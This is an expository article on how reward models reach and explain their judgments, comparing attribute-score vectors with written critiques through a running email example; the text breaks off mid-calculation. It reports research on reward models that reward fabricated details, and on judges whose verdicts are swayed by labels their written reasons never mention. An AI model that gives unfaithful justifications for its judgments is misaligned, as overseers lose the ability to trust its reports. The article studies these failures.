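# Attribute Scores and Written Critiques as Explanations of Reward Model Judgments

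## What a reward judgment is and what an explanation of it must do

A reward model is a program, usually a modified language model, that scores or compares another language model's answers. Developers use its output where they would otherwise need a person's opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to produce more answers like those that scored well. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, also describes uses outside training. A developer can have the language model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score, or can give it the reward model's judgment so that it revises its answer. A reward model's final output for a case is its verdict, which may be a score for one answer or a choice between two.

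Reward models get their standards from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label for the answer that a person preferred. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, explains that developers use pairs because people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. On some labelling forms, people also rate how much better one answer is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers mostly reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Rankings can also be split into pairs. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, people ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

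Suppose a shop employee asks a language model for an email of at most 100 words that apologizes to a customer for a late parcel and offers a refund. Answer A is accurate and warm but runs to 160 words. Answer B has 95 words, but its tone is cool, it gets the delivery date wrong by a day, it words the refund offer vaguely, and it includes the customer's home address for no reason. The reward model picks B.

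### From two scores to a probability

In the plainest kind of reward model, the scalar kind, that verdict comes from two numbers. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model and add a small linear layer, which converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single score, r. Suppose that A scores 2.4 and B scores 3.1. The probability that a person prefers B is then the logistic function of the difference:

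P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

For a difference of 0.7, the probability is about 0.67. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 as a way to turn comparisons into scores. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength and that B's chance of beating A is B's strength divided by the sum of A's and B's strengths. Writing each strength as e^r gives the logistic form.

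Training uses the same formula to fit the scores to labellers' choices. For each labelled pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the chosen answer. If the labeller chose B, the loss in the example is 0.40. If the labeller chose A, it is 1.10, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. Training doesn't use the labeller's reasons, so choosing B for its length has the same effect as clicking on it by mistake.

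The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, and B's 3.1 is neither good nor bad on its own. Scores also rank all answers to a prompt from worst to best, but human preferences do not always fit such a ranking. As Lambert notes in the lecture, on complex matters people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that.

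### Why a single number is hard to question

The employee who receives answer B might object that it is cold and has the wrong date, but a scalar reward model gives no reasons to dispute. The gap of 0.7 could come from the word limit, from the home address, which makes the email look specific, or from a general preference for short answers, which would do harm on the next prompt that calls for a long one. The two scores would be the same in each case. Lambert's lecture lists what a single score reflects: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the labeller's psychology and culture and the layout of the labelling screen. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, call the resulting models large black boxes whose predictions nobody can explain.

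This worry is practical, because good scores don't reliably come from good reasons. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, looked for bad reasons behind the scores of Skywork-V2-8B, a Bradley-Terry reward model that then ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. A language model read scored answers and proposed features that might be raising the scores. Other language models then rewrote answers to change only the proposed feature, as far as possible, and the researchers compared the reward model's scores with the choices of a strong judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. On most conversational topics, putting three spaces between words instead of one tended to raise the score. More seriously, for questions about events that never happened, adding specific, plausible, false details to answers raised the score by 2.52 points on average, while the judge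 preferred the falsified version in only about 16% of comparisons. By the formula above, a gap of 2.52 corresponds to a preference probability of 93%. Using the judge as a stand-in for people is a weakness of the method, though few people would defend either preference.

Other reward models have problems like Skywork's. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured five high-quality reward models and found persistent biases involving length, flattery of the user and overconfidence. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, describes a reward model for web pages that developers had trained on human judgments of appearance. The model scored one page above another for its visual layout even though the higher-scoring page had broken buttons. The researchers could not see this pattern from the scores alone, and found it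 only after they extracted a written list of criteria that reproduced the model's choices.

### One verdict with two explanations

Some reward models therefore deliver an explanation along with the verdict, and there are two main forms. One is a list of scores on dimensions that the developers fixed and named in advance, an attribute vector. For the invented emails, on a scale from 0 to 4, it might look like this:

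| Attribute | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4 | 3 |
| Tone | 4 | 2 |
| Clarity | 4 | 2 |
| Fit to the requested length | 0 | 4 |

A scores higher than B on three of the four attributes, but B wins because each score is multiplied by a weight for its attribute. With weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, in the order of the table, the totals are 2.4 for A and 3.1 for B.

The other form is a critique, which is free text that assesses the answers. A generative reward model is a language model that writes a critique and then gives its verdict. It might write: "Answer A is warm and accurate, but at 160 words it breaks the user's limit of 100. Answer B stays within the limit and still covers the apology, the new delivery date and the refund. Answer B is therefore the better answer."

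Both explanations centre on the length limit, but they fail in different ways. In the table, the wrong date lowers B's correctness score by one point, so a reader can see that something is wrong but not what. The critique lists the date as a point in B's favour. Neither explanation mentions the home address. The table has no column for privacy, so it had no place for the address, but the critique could have included it because a critique can cover any issue.

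### Four tests for an explanation

Comparing the two forms takes more than one yardstick, because an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation states what actually produced the verdict. Both explanations above are largely faithful if the reward model chose B for its length, but neither is if the home address was decisive. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, and much later work takes its definition from that paper. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it must omit something, and a critic can always find a case where it fails. The practical question is whether it is faithful enough, and on which kinds of input.

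Accuracy applies to the verdict rather than the explanation. It is usually measured as label accuracy, the share of cases in which the verdict matches the human preference label. The comparison includes it because a form of explanation that made the judgments worse would be a poor choice. Label accuracy is only as reliable as the labels. A labeller who treats the 100-word limit as binding will choose B, and one who notices the home address will probably choose A, so whether a verdict counts as correct depends on who labelled the case. In a lecture, Lambert calls benchmark accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because developers ultimately want a better language model.

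Ease of checking is how little work and knowledge a person needs to find out whether the explanation's statements about the answers are true. The critique's figure of 160 words can be confirmed in a few seconds with a word counter. Checking the critique's remark about the delivery date requires access to the order record. A tone score of 2 is harder to check because there is no fact to look up, so a person can only compare it with someone else's opinion.

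Ease of correction is how directly a person who has found a mistake can stop the reward model from repeating it, without making other judgments worse. A developer can change an attribute's weight, which helps if tone counts for too little but can't correct a mistake about privacy if privacy has no score. Anyone can rewrite a critique, but the new text changes the verdict only if the verdict depends on the text. Even with explicit written criteria, Sodhi and colleagues leave open how reliably an edit to the criteria would lead to a better language model after training.

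### Faithful, convincing and human-like explanations

Faithfulness is the easiest of the four to mistake for something else, such as plausibility, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for how convincing an explanation sounds. They argue that people's ratings can measure only plausibility, since anyone who could tell by reading an explanation whether it matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. Testing whether explanations make users better at their jobs does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its output.

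An experiment on the reward model can serve as evidence. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) take a behaviour that an explanation names as the reason for a higher score, add it to the losing answer, remove it from the winning one, and have the same reward model score both again. For the emails, this would mean cutting A to under 100 words and padding B to 160. If length was the reason, A's score should rise and B's should fall. The researchers asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, to explain the preferences of three scalar reward models, and its explanations passed in both directions only 35% to 38% of the time. An explainer that they trained on the results of such experiments reached 38% to 48%. Some of the failures may come from the rewriting, which can change more than the behaviour being tested. Still, GPT-4o writes well and its reasons held up only about a third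 of the time, which is a good reason not to judge explanations by their fluency. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, adds that all such tests are proxies, each with its own assumptions, because nobody can observe the decision process directly.

The other candidate is agreement with human reasons, the degree to which an explanation cites the reasons that people gave for the same verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this by splitting the human reasons into separate points and counting how many appear in the model's list. In one case, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product named "Tips". Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both chose the same answer as the human expert. The list from o3 matched three of the expert's four points, including that the losing answer broke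 the limit and never named the product. The list from o3-mini matched none. The strengths it cited were the winner's emoji, its clear labels and its statement that it kept to the limit, which is different from a check of the character count.

The paper calls this pattern, a right verdict for the wrong reasons, "deceptive alignment". The phrase is misleading here because the measurement cannot rule out that emoji and labels really did influence o3-mini. If they did, its list was an accurate account of poor judgment. The term "fidelity" in *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) can cause a similar confusion. The fidelity score counts correct verdicts whose critiques also match a reference critique, so it measures agreement with someone else's reasons, not faithfulness.

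An explanation can convince readers and match a person's reasons without being faithful, as an experiment in *The Silent Judge* (2025) illustrates. A language model compared two answers, one labelled as new (2025) and the other as old (1950). Swapping the labels shifted verdicts towards whichever answer carried the newer date, but none of the written justifications gave the date as a reason. Suppose that answer B carried the newer label, that the label decided the case, and that the reward model then wrote the three-sentence critique above. The critique would convince most readers, since its word counts are correct, and it would agree with a labeller who chose B for its length. But it would be unfaithful, and swapping the labels would reveal this because the verdict would go to A. Conversely, if a reward model scored B higher for the spaces between its words and reported this, its explanation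 would be faithful but would convince nobody and match no person's reasons.

Marioriyad, Asgari and Ghahroodi (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran a wider version with six judge models and labels for source, date, age, gender, ethnicity and education. Some models mentioned some of the labels when they judged answers to factual questions. In creative writing, where readers have less to check a verdict against, the labels could shift verdicts a lot without being mentioned.

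## How scores on named dimensions produce and explain a judgment

A reward model that outputs an attribute vector reaches its verdict in four steps. Its developers choose the dimensions in advance. For each case, the model then scores both answers on every dimension, combines each answer's scores into a total, and picks the answer with the higher total. Most designs combine the scores by a weighted sum:

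r = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + … + w_n s_n = Σ w_k s_k

Here s_k is the answer's score on attribute k, and w_k is the attribute weight. Both answers go through the same formula, so the gap between their totals splits into one term per attribute:

r_B − r_A = Σ w_k (s_k(B) − s_k(A))

Each term is a contribution to the gap, and the contributions add up to it exactly, so together they fully account for the last step of the judgment. They do not explain how the model arrived at the scores, and experiments are needed to test whether a score measures the attribute it is named for.

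### The two emails, attribute by attribute

Suppose that another developer judges the two emails to the shop's customer. This developer uses a scale from 1 to 5 and a different list of attributes:

| Attribute | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Contribution to B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.4 | 4 | 3 | −0.4 |
| Instruction following | 0.3 | 2 | 5 | +0.9 |
| Tone | 0.2 | 5 | 3 | −0.4 |
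| Conciseness | 0.1 | 3 | 4 | +0.1 |
| Total | | 3.5 | 3.7 | +0.2 |

B wins by 0.2, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 0.55 probability that B is preferred. The last column shows that B's lead on instruction following, which comes from keeping to the 100-word limit, outweighs B's wrong date and cool tone. Without the instruction-following term, A would win by 0.7.

An attribute's contribution to the judgment is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two answers' scores. Correctness has the largest weight in the table, but it counted against the winner. Tone has half the weight of correctness but counted just as much against B, because the answers differ by two points on tone and only one on correctness. An attribute on which both answers score the same contributes nothing, however large its weight.

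A small change in the weights can also reverse the verdict. If the developer moves 0.1 of weight from instruction following to tone, A's total becomes 3.8 and B's 3.5, so A wins even though the emails and their scores haven't changed. The source of the weights therefore matters a great deal, and designs differ more on this than on anything else.

### Scores from human ratings

One way to get attribute scores is to have people rate answers and train a model to predict the ratings. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA data set for which about 1,000 annotators rated answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer. The guidelines define every point on each scale. For correctness, a 4 means that the answer contains nothing false and leaves out nothing necessary, while a 3 allows a small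 omission. Annotators judge verbosity relative to what the user expects, so two answers of equal length can get different ratings if one user asked a yes-or-no question and the other asked for an essay.

The researchers then added a linear layer to a language model and trained it to output five scores for any answer. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, each of these scores has meaning on its own, because a correctness score of 4, for example, refers to the same written standard on every prompt.

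Some attributes are harder to rate than others. After the researchers removed unreliable ratings, annotators agreed well on helpfulness and correctness, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 for each (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For coherence and complexity it was only 0.43. Coherence will also seldom contribute much to a verdict, or help explain it, because the answers averaged 3.6 out of 4 on coherence and two answers seldom differ much.

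Wang, Dong and colleagues chose the weights by searching for the values that best separated good answers from bad ones on the benchmark RewardBench. In the version built on the language model Llama 3 70B, the weights were 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. An example from the rating guidelines shows how these weights work. A user asks whether a paragraph about a song contains any religious comments, yes or no. One answer is "No", and the other is a full sentence with the same meaning. The guidelines give both answers 4 for correctness and 4 for coherence. The one-word answer gets 4 for helpfulness, 0 for complexity and 0 for verbosity, while the full sentence gets 3, 1 and 2 on the same dimensions.

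If the model predicted exactly these ratings, the one-word answer would win by 0.9. It would gain 0.65 for helpfulness and 0.8 for brevity, and lose 0.55 for simpler language. Few people would want the answer to a yes-or-no question to lose half a point for plain vocabulary, but readers can question the preference for complex language because it is a separate term. When the researchers used their 70B reward model to train language models, they kept only the terms for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The same scores can therefore be weighted differently for different purposes.

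### Compositional preference models

Human ratings on five attributes are expensive. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) had already shown how to score attributes without them. They ask an existing language model a separate question about each attribute, which they call a feature. They give the model the conversation, ask whether the reply is, for example, factually correct, and request only a number from 1 to 10.

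They used 13 such features. Eight are merits: helpfulness, specificity, understanding of the user's intent, factuality, ease of understanding, relevance, readability and sufficient detail. The other five are faults: bias, repetition, excessive length, failure to consider the user's context, and failure to consider individual preferences. A fourteenth feature is the length of the answer, which can be measured without a language model. One version used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as the scorer, and another used Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller open model with three billion parameters.

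The weights come from people's choices. Go and colleagues took 20,000 examples from each of two collections of preference pairs, one of conversations with an AI assistant and one of replies to Reddit posts. They rescaled every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, subtracted one answer's scores from the other's, and fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer people had preferred. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum in place of the opaque score:

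P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−Σ w_k (s_k(B) − s_k(A)))

Training therefore sets only 14 numbers. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the largest weights on the assistant conversations were 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for sufficient detail and 0.187 for factuality.

In one published example, the question is what a person can create with the programming language Java. One reply is a sentence about applications that run on a computer, and the other is just the word "Robots". Go and colleagues list five of the rescaled scores for each reply. Multiplying the difference in each score by its weight gives the sentence a lead of 0.42 from factuality, 0.23 from detail, 0.17 from helpfulness, 0.10 from consideration of context and nothing from readability. The replies differ most on consideration of context, but that feature has a weight of only 0.043, so it contributes little.

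Because the model has few weights, the fit also changes little from one sample of data to another. The researchers trained pairs of models on separate sets of 10,000 examples and compared how they scored the same answers. The two compositional models gave similar scores, while the scores from two ordinary reward models diverged. This stability matters for explanation because weights that changed with every sample would reveal little about what people prefer.

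The weights change when the scorer changes. With Flan-T5-XL, helpfulness fell from first place to ninth, consideration of context rose from tenth to first, and the weight of readability went from 0.184 to −0.120. Go and colleagues describe the order of the features as generally consistent except for a few, which overstates the consistency, though detail and factuality did keep second and third place. Most of the features also rise and fall together. When two attributes carry nearly the same information, a regression can put the weight on either one with little effect on its predictions. A weight of 0.037 for helpfulness may therefore be low because other features already carried the same information, rather than because people care little about helpfulness.

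A feature's name can also mislead readers about the direction of its scale. The feature called "biased" is scored from 1 (very biased) to 10 (not biased at all), so its positive weight rewards lack of bias. A reader who sees only the names and weights would think it rewards bias.

### ArmoRM

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that produces all its scores in one pass through one network. This is faster than asking a language model 13 questions about every answer. Wang, Xiong and colleagues started from an existing scalar reward model with eight billion parameters. They replaced its output layer with a linear layer that converts the internal state at the end of the answer into 19 scores, and trained only this layer.

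The training data are ratings rather than preference pairs. Wang, Xiong and colleagues argue that reducing ratings to pairs discards information, since two answers rated 1 and 5 produce the same label as two answers rated 2 and 3. They combined eight data sets and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Five of the scores are the attributes of HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. Five come from UltraFeedback, a collection rated by GPT-4, and five concern code. One is for safety, and the last three are single ratings from other collections.

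ArmoRM's list of attributes is long partly because it keeps similar ones separate. It has one helpfulness score learned from human raters and another learned from GPT-4, since the two followed different instructions. Some of the 19 attributes hardly count as dimensions. UltraFeedback's "overall score", for example, is a general rating of the answer, so if it contributes most to a verdict, the reader learns only that the preferred answer was rated higher overall.

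Most of the scores tended to be higher for wordier answers. To remove this, ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

s'_k = s_k − λ_k s_verbosity

The researchers chose each λ_k so that the corrected score has no rank correlation with verbosity across the UltraFeedback answers. With a λ of 0.3, an answer that scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for verbosity would get a corrected helpfulness score of 0.62. The correction uses the model's predicted verbosity rating rather than a word count, so it can only be as good as that prediction. The correlation may also return on other kinds of prompt.

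The last part, the gating network, takes the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The researchers trained it on ten sets of preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss while keeping everything else fixed. They let the weights vary with the prompt because they wanted safety to count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and very little when it asks for help with mathematics.

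The 19 weights explain only part of the judgment, because the correction subtracts a share of the verbosity score from each score it adjusts. Verbosity therefore lowers the total through every other attribute. The gating network's weight for verbosity is zero or more, so someone who looked only at the weights would miss this penalty. To see it, a person has to compute the contributions from the uncorrected scores and add up all the verbosity terms.

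### When the weights depend on the prompt

ArmoRM's gating network takes only the prompt as input, so two answers to the same prompt always get the same weights. The gap between them still splits exactly:

r_B − r_A = Σ w_k(x) (s'_k(B) − s'_k(A))

where x is the prompt. If the weights also changed from one answer to the other, part of the gap would come from the change in weights and would belong to no attribute in particular.

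A gating network produces a separate list of weights for each prompt, so no single list describes the model. If the weights were fixed, a person could read one short list, object that tone counts for too little, and know that the objection applied to every prompt. With gating, tone might have a weight of 0.2 for the shop's email and 0.3 for a letter of condolence, and in the email example a shift of that size was enough to reverse the verdict. Averaging the weights over many prompts gives a summary, but it depends on which prompts are included.

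*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is a software library for studying the inner workings of reward models. In a scalar reward model, the score rises along one fixed direction in the space of internal states, and the library's tools measure everything against that direction. ArmoRM has no single direction of this kind, so the library uses the average of the directions for the 19 attributes, which treats them all as equally important.

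The weights the gating network assigns don't explain why tone should count for 0.3 on this prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues built the network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about six million parameters, compared with 14 in a compositional preference model. The scores and weights show exactly how each verdict was calculated, but the weights come from another network that nobody can interpret.

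Later researchers tried to give the weights more guidance than preference labels provide. In *Learning What Matters*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) built VL-MDR, a reward model for answers to questions about images. It has 21 named dimensions, including object counting, geometry and privacy. For each prompt, it picks the three that seem most relevant and divides all the weight among them, leaving the other 18 at zero. To teach it which dimensions are relevant, the researchers had three large models choose the top three for each training example and kept only the examples on which the models agreed.

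An explanation with three terms is much easier to read than one with 19, but a flaw on any of the 18 dimensions left out cannot affect the verdict. A model like VL-MDR would have a privacy score that covers the home address in answer B, but that score would count only if the model had ranked privacy among the top three dimensions for the prompt, which asks for a short apology.

*VRM* (2026) derives target weights from attribute scores instead. During training, it rescales the preferred answer's scores and converts them into weights that sum to 1, on the assumption that the preferred answer is strong where people cared most. This step is doubtful because the calculation leaves out the rejected answer. An attribute on which both answers were equally strong can therefore get a large weight, even though it could not have been the reason for the preference.

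A prompt may not contain enough information to set the weights. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes an ideal in which both the relevant dimensions and their weights depend on the prompt and the two answers together. For example, nothing in the employee's request suggests that privacy will matter until one of the answers includes the home address. The gap between two answers' scores would still split exactly into a contribution from each dimension, because both answers would share the same weights. But an answer's total score would change with the answer it was compared to, so training algorithms that need a score for a single answer could not use it directly.

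### Recent designs with fixed weights

Other researchers went back to weights that stay the same for every prompt. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) is built much like ArmoRM, with linear layers on a frozen reward model that produce the scores. It has only five attributes: accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to context and style. The reward is the plain average of the five scores, so each contributes one fifth of its value.

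Each of the five attributes stands for five written criteria. A language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, proposed criteria from 70 preference pairs, a second model checked whether they led to people's verdicts, and GPT-6.1-Sol condensed those that passed. GPT-6.1-Sol and another model, DeepSeek-4.1-flash, then rated the answers to 10,000 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average of the two ratings became the training target. Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that 70 pairs from one general category are a narrow basis for the list, and that outsiders cannot audit a closed model's ratings.

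With equal weights, readers don't need a table of coefficients, but the weights aren't neutral. If a developer lists one quality under two names, it counts twice. For the emails, equal weights would give A an average of 3.5 and B an average of 3.75. B would still win, but tone would now lower its average by 0.5 and correctness by only 0.25. A developer who chooses equal weights is treating a wrong delivery date as no more important than an equally large difference in warmth.

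Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, stayed closer to the compositional design. Ten language-model judges, each with written instructions for one dimension, score an answer, and a learned formula combines their scores. The formula is a generalized additive model, which replaces each weight with a curve:

r = f_1(s_1) + f_2(s_2) + … + f_n(s_n)

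With a curve, raising truthfulness from 2 to 3 can count for more than raising it from 8 to 9. The total still splits into one term per attribute, but a reader needs ten curves instead of ten numbers.

The researchers compared this formula with a small neural network that can combine the ten scores in any way, for example by letting conciseness matter only when an answer is truthful. The additive model explained 57.5% of the variation in the preference scores, the neural network 57.8%, and a simple average 49.8%. Giving up the additive model's exact split would therefore have gained almost nothing here. However, a language model produced the preference scores while playing 14 characters, such as a child, a professor and a chief executive. For real people, the importance of one quality might depend more on the others than it did for these characters.

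The ranking of the judges illustrates the case for a gating network. Truthfulness and instruction following ranked among the most important, and harmlessness among the least. The importance measure is based on statistical significance, so it reflects how certain an effect is rather than how large. Still, any fixed formula will tend to give little influence to a dimension that matters on only a few prompts, even when scoring those prompts.

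A reward model can score named dimensions and still produce a judgment that can't be divided into a contribution from each one. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) trains a separate expert for each of several named capabilities, such as empathy in role play. Each expert can output a score for its capability, but the final step instead feeds the experts' internal representations into a neural network, because the capabilities may be related in ways that single numbers would miss. A developer can still look at the capability scores, but the final judgment is not a sum of them, so the developer can't tell how much each one contributed.

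### Components found first and named afterwards

All the designs so far start with a named dimension and train or prompt a model to score it. Researchers can also look for components inside a model or data set first and then try to name them.

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) applies a standard statistical method to embeddings, the vectors by which a language model represents text. The method finds directions along which the data vary, all at right angles to one another. Any preference that a linear layer can express is then a weighted sum of these directions:

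w = Σ k_i w_i

The split is as exact as in the email example but has many more parts. A model whose vectors have 4,096 entries yields 4,096 directions, none of which has a label such as "tone".

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal state as a small number of active features from a large collection. The resulting reward model, SARM, traces a reward back to individual features and to the parts of the text that activated them. The paper does not use named attributes because ratings on many dimensions are expensive and each attribute score is itself opaque. The second objection is fair, since the tone score of 3 in the email table is as unexplained as a scalar reward model's single total.

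If developers choose a name such as "tone" first, the score may in practice respond to something other than what they wanted. A component that is found first and named afterward is certainly part of the model's calculation, but someone has to work out what it responds to, usually by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, and the name they give it may be wrong or too narrow.

Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, derive features from the data but express them in plain language from the start. GPT-4o compares texts and proposes statements that are true of some and false of others. After removing duplicates and rare features, the procedure keeps the statements that most help a smaller language model predict the original texts. No person writes or selects the features. Preference models built on these yes-or-no features matched or exceeded models that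 used the features of Go and colleagues. The procedure favours features that distinguish the texts from one another, which may not be the ones people care about, so weights fitted to human choices are still needed to show which features matter.

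## How written critiques produce and explain a judgment

A training algorithm cannot use prose, so a generative reward model has to derive a score or a choice from its critique. A neural network performs this step, so nobody can repeat it by hand the way they can repeat the sum that turns attribute scores into a total. Designs differ in how they get a number out of the network.

### Where the number comes from

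The simplest design, usually called LLM-as-a-judge, needs no training. A developer gives an ordinary language model the prompt, both answers, and an instruction to explain its assessment and finish with a marker for A or B. A short program then extracts the marker as the verdict. The model generates this marker the same way it generates the rest of its text, as a likely continuation of what came before.

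Scores can be extracted from the text in the same way. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that can judge one answer or several at once. It writes a critique that gives each answer a whole number from 1 to 10, and a program copies out the numbers. If it gave the short email an 8 and the warm one a 7, the scores would look like entries in an attribute vector, but the model would have written them as part of the critique instead of calculating them with a formula.

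A written verdict doesn't show how close the decision was. Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a probability for every possible next token. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses one of these probabilities as the reward. Its model checks solutions to mathematics problems by writing a critique, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The reward is the probability that the next token is "Yes". In one problem, a man buys two services that cost $10 each, less 20%. The solution overlooked the word "each" and counted $8 for the two services instead of $16. A scalar reward model gave it 0.999 out of 1. The critique identified the faulty step and gave the correct $16, and the probability of "Yes", averaged over several critiques, was 0.0015.

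To choose between two answers, A and B, *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) compares the probabilities of the tokens that stand for them. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of scoring the classic method for generative reward models.

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, instead keep the scoring layer of a scalar reward model. The model first writes a critique of one answer, and the scoring layer then computes a score from the prompt, the answer and the critique. In their example, a user asks how to improve reward models. The critique accepts the answer's suggestions as correct but objects that the answer doesn't mention writing critiques, and the score is 0.379. A reader can see the scoring layer's inputs but not why the score was 0.379 rather than 0.5. The model also critiques each answer separately,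 so when two answers get different scores, neither critique compares them. Wu and Liu and colleagues call such models semi-scalar, while the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts them as a special type of generative reward model.

The writer and the scorer can also be different models. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) uses one language model to write critiques and a separately trained reward model to read them and produce the score. With a scorer built on a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on the reasoning questions of RewardBench was 55% without critiques, 75% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, and 43% with critiques from a small Llama 2 chat model. Since bad critiques lowered accuracy, the scorer was clearly using the text. A critic model can also write for a human judge.

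Critiques take computing time, and some recent models write them only when they seem necessary. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes a model that can switch between scoring directly and reasoning in writing first. In *Reason Only When Needed*, Salim (2026) has a model generate several outputs in parallel and write out its reasoning only when those outputs suggest that it is uncertain. Confident verdicts then come without an explanation. This sensibly saves computation if the critiques are there for accuracy, but it removes them from some of the cases where a person would most want one. For example, Skywork-V2-8B's large score gaps in favour of invented details would have looked like confidence and so would not have triggered a critique.

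### Learning critiques by imitation

Developers usually start by training the model to reproduce critiques that end in a correct verdict, token by token, much as language models learn from any other text. Good critiques are hard to find because most preference data consist of labels without reasons.

One source of critiques for training is the model itself. Mahan and colleagues had a judge based on Llama 3.1 8B write critiques of labelled pairs, then trained it on the critiques whose verdicts matched the labels. Its accuracy on new pairs from the same data set stayed at about 67%. It reached 74% only when they also used the critiques with wrong verdicts, training the model to make critiques with correct verdicts more likely relative to them. Zhang and colleagues explain that filtering by verdict does little to raise quality because a model that guesses is right half the time, so many poor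 critiques pass the filter.

Training critiques can also come from a model that already knows the correct verdict. For the RM-R1 family of reward models, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) showed OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet each pair of responses with its label and asked for reasoning that justified the label. About 8,700 such texts were enough for imitation training. DeepSeek-GRM's developers gave the label as a hint in only some of their sampling, and they noticed that the model sometimes took shortcuts in the resulting critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. This is to be expected, because a model that is given the verdict doesn't need to work it out. A model trained on such texts learns what a good justification looks like, but it may not learn to use the text to reach its judgment.

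Critique-out-Loud must also train a scoring layer, so its training has three steps. The model first learns to imitate critiques by Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model that stands in for human critics. It then writes its own critiques of all the training answers, and these replace the originals. Finally, the researchers add the scoring layer and train it on the model's own critiques with the Bradley-Terry loss, while still training the model to write critiques so that it doesn't lose the skill. When they trained the scoring layer on the larger model's critiques instead, accuracy fell significantly, because in use the layer receives only the weaker model's critiques.

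*MM-RLHF* (2025) applies the same design to models that handle images as well as text, but makes the opposite choice by training its scoring layer on critiques based on human annotations. After training, the layer takes the model's own critiques as input. The annotators' notes were too brief to help much, so the researchers trained on enhanced versions.

Developers now take considerable care over the texts that reward models learn to imitate. For RightDiff, a reward model from November 2026, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) withhold the label from the model that writes the examples. That model first lists the differences between the two answers, quotes the passages that show each one, and marks each difference as material or immaterial. It gives its verdict only afterwards. For the emails, the wrong delivery date would be material, and a decorative heading would not. The researchers then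 discard any example whose verdict disagrees with the label or whose quotations do not appear word for word in the answers. This guards against invented evidence, but not against accurate quotations that had nothing to do with the choice.

### Rewarding the verdict

After imitation, the model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own critiques and a simple rule rewards it for the right verdict. If the reward depends only on the verdict, this is called outcome-only training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes the usual procedure, which uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

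Suppose that the labeller preferred email B. The model writes five critiques of the pair, each ending in a verdict. Three choose B and get a reward of 1, and two choose A and get 0. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each critique's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation:

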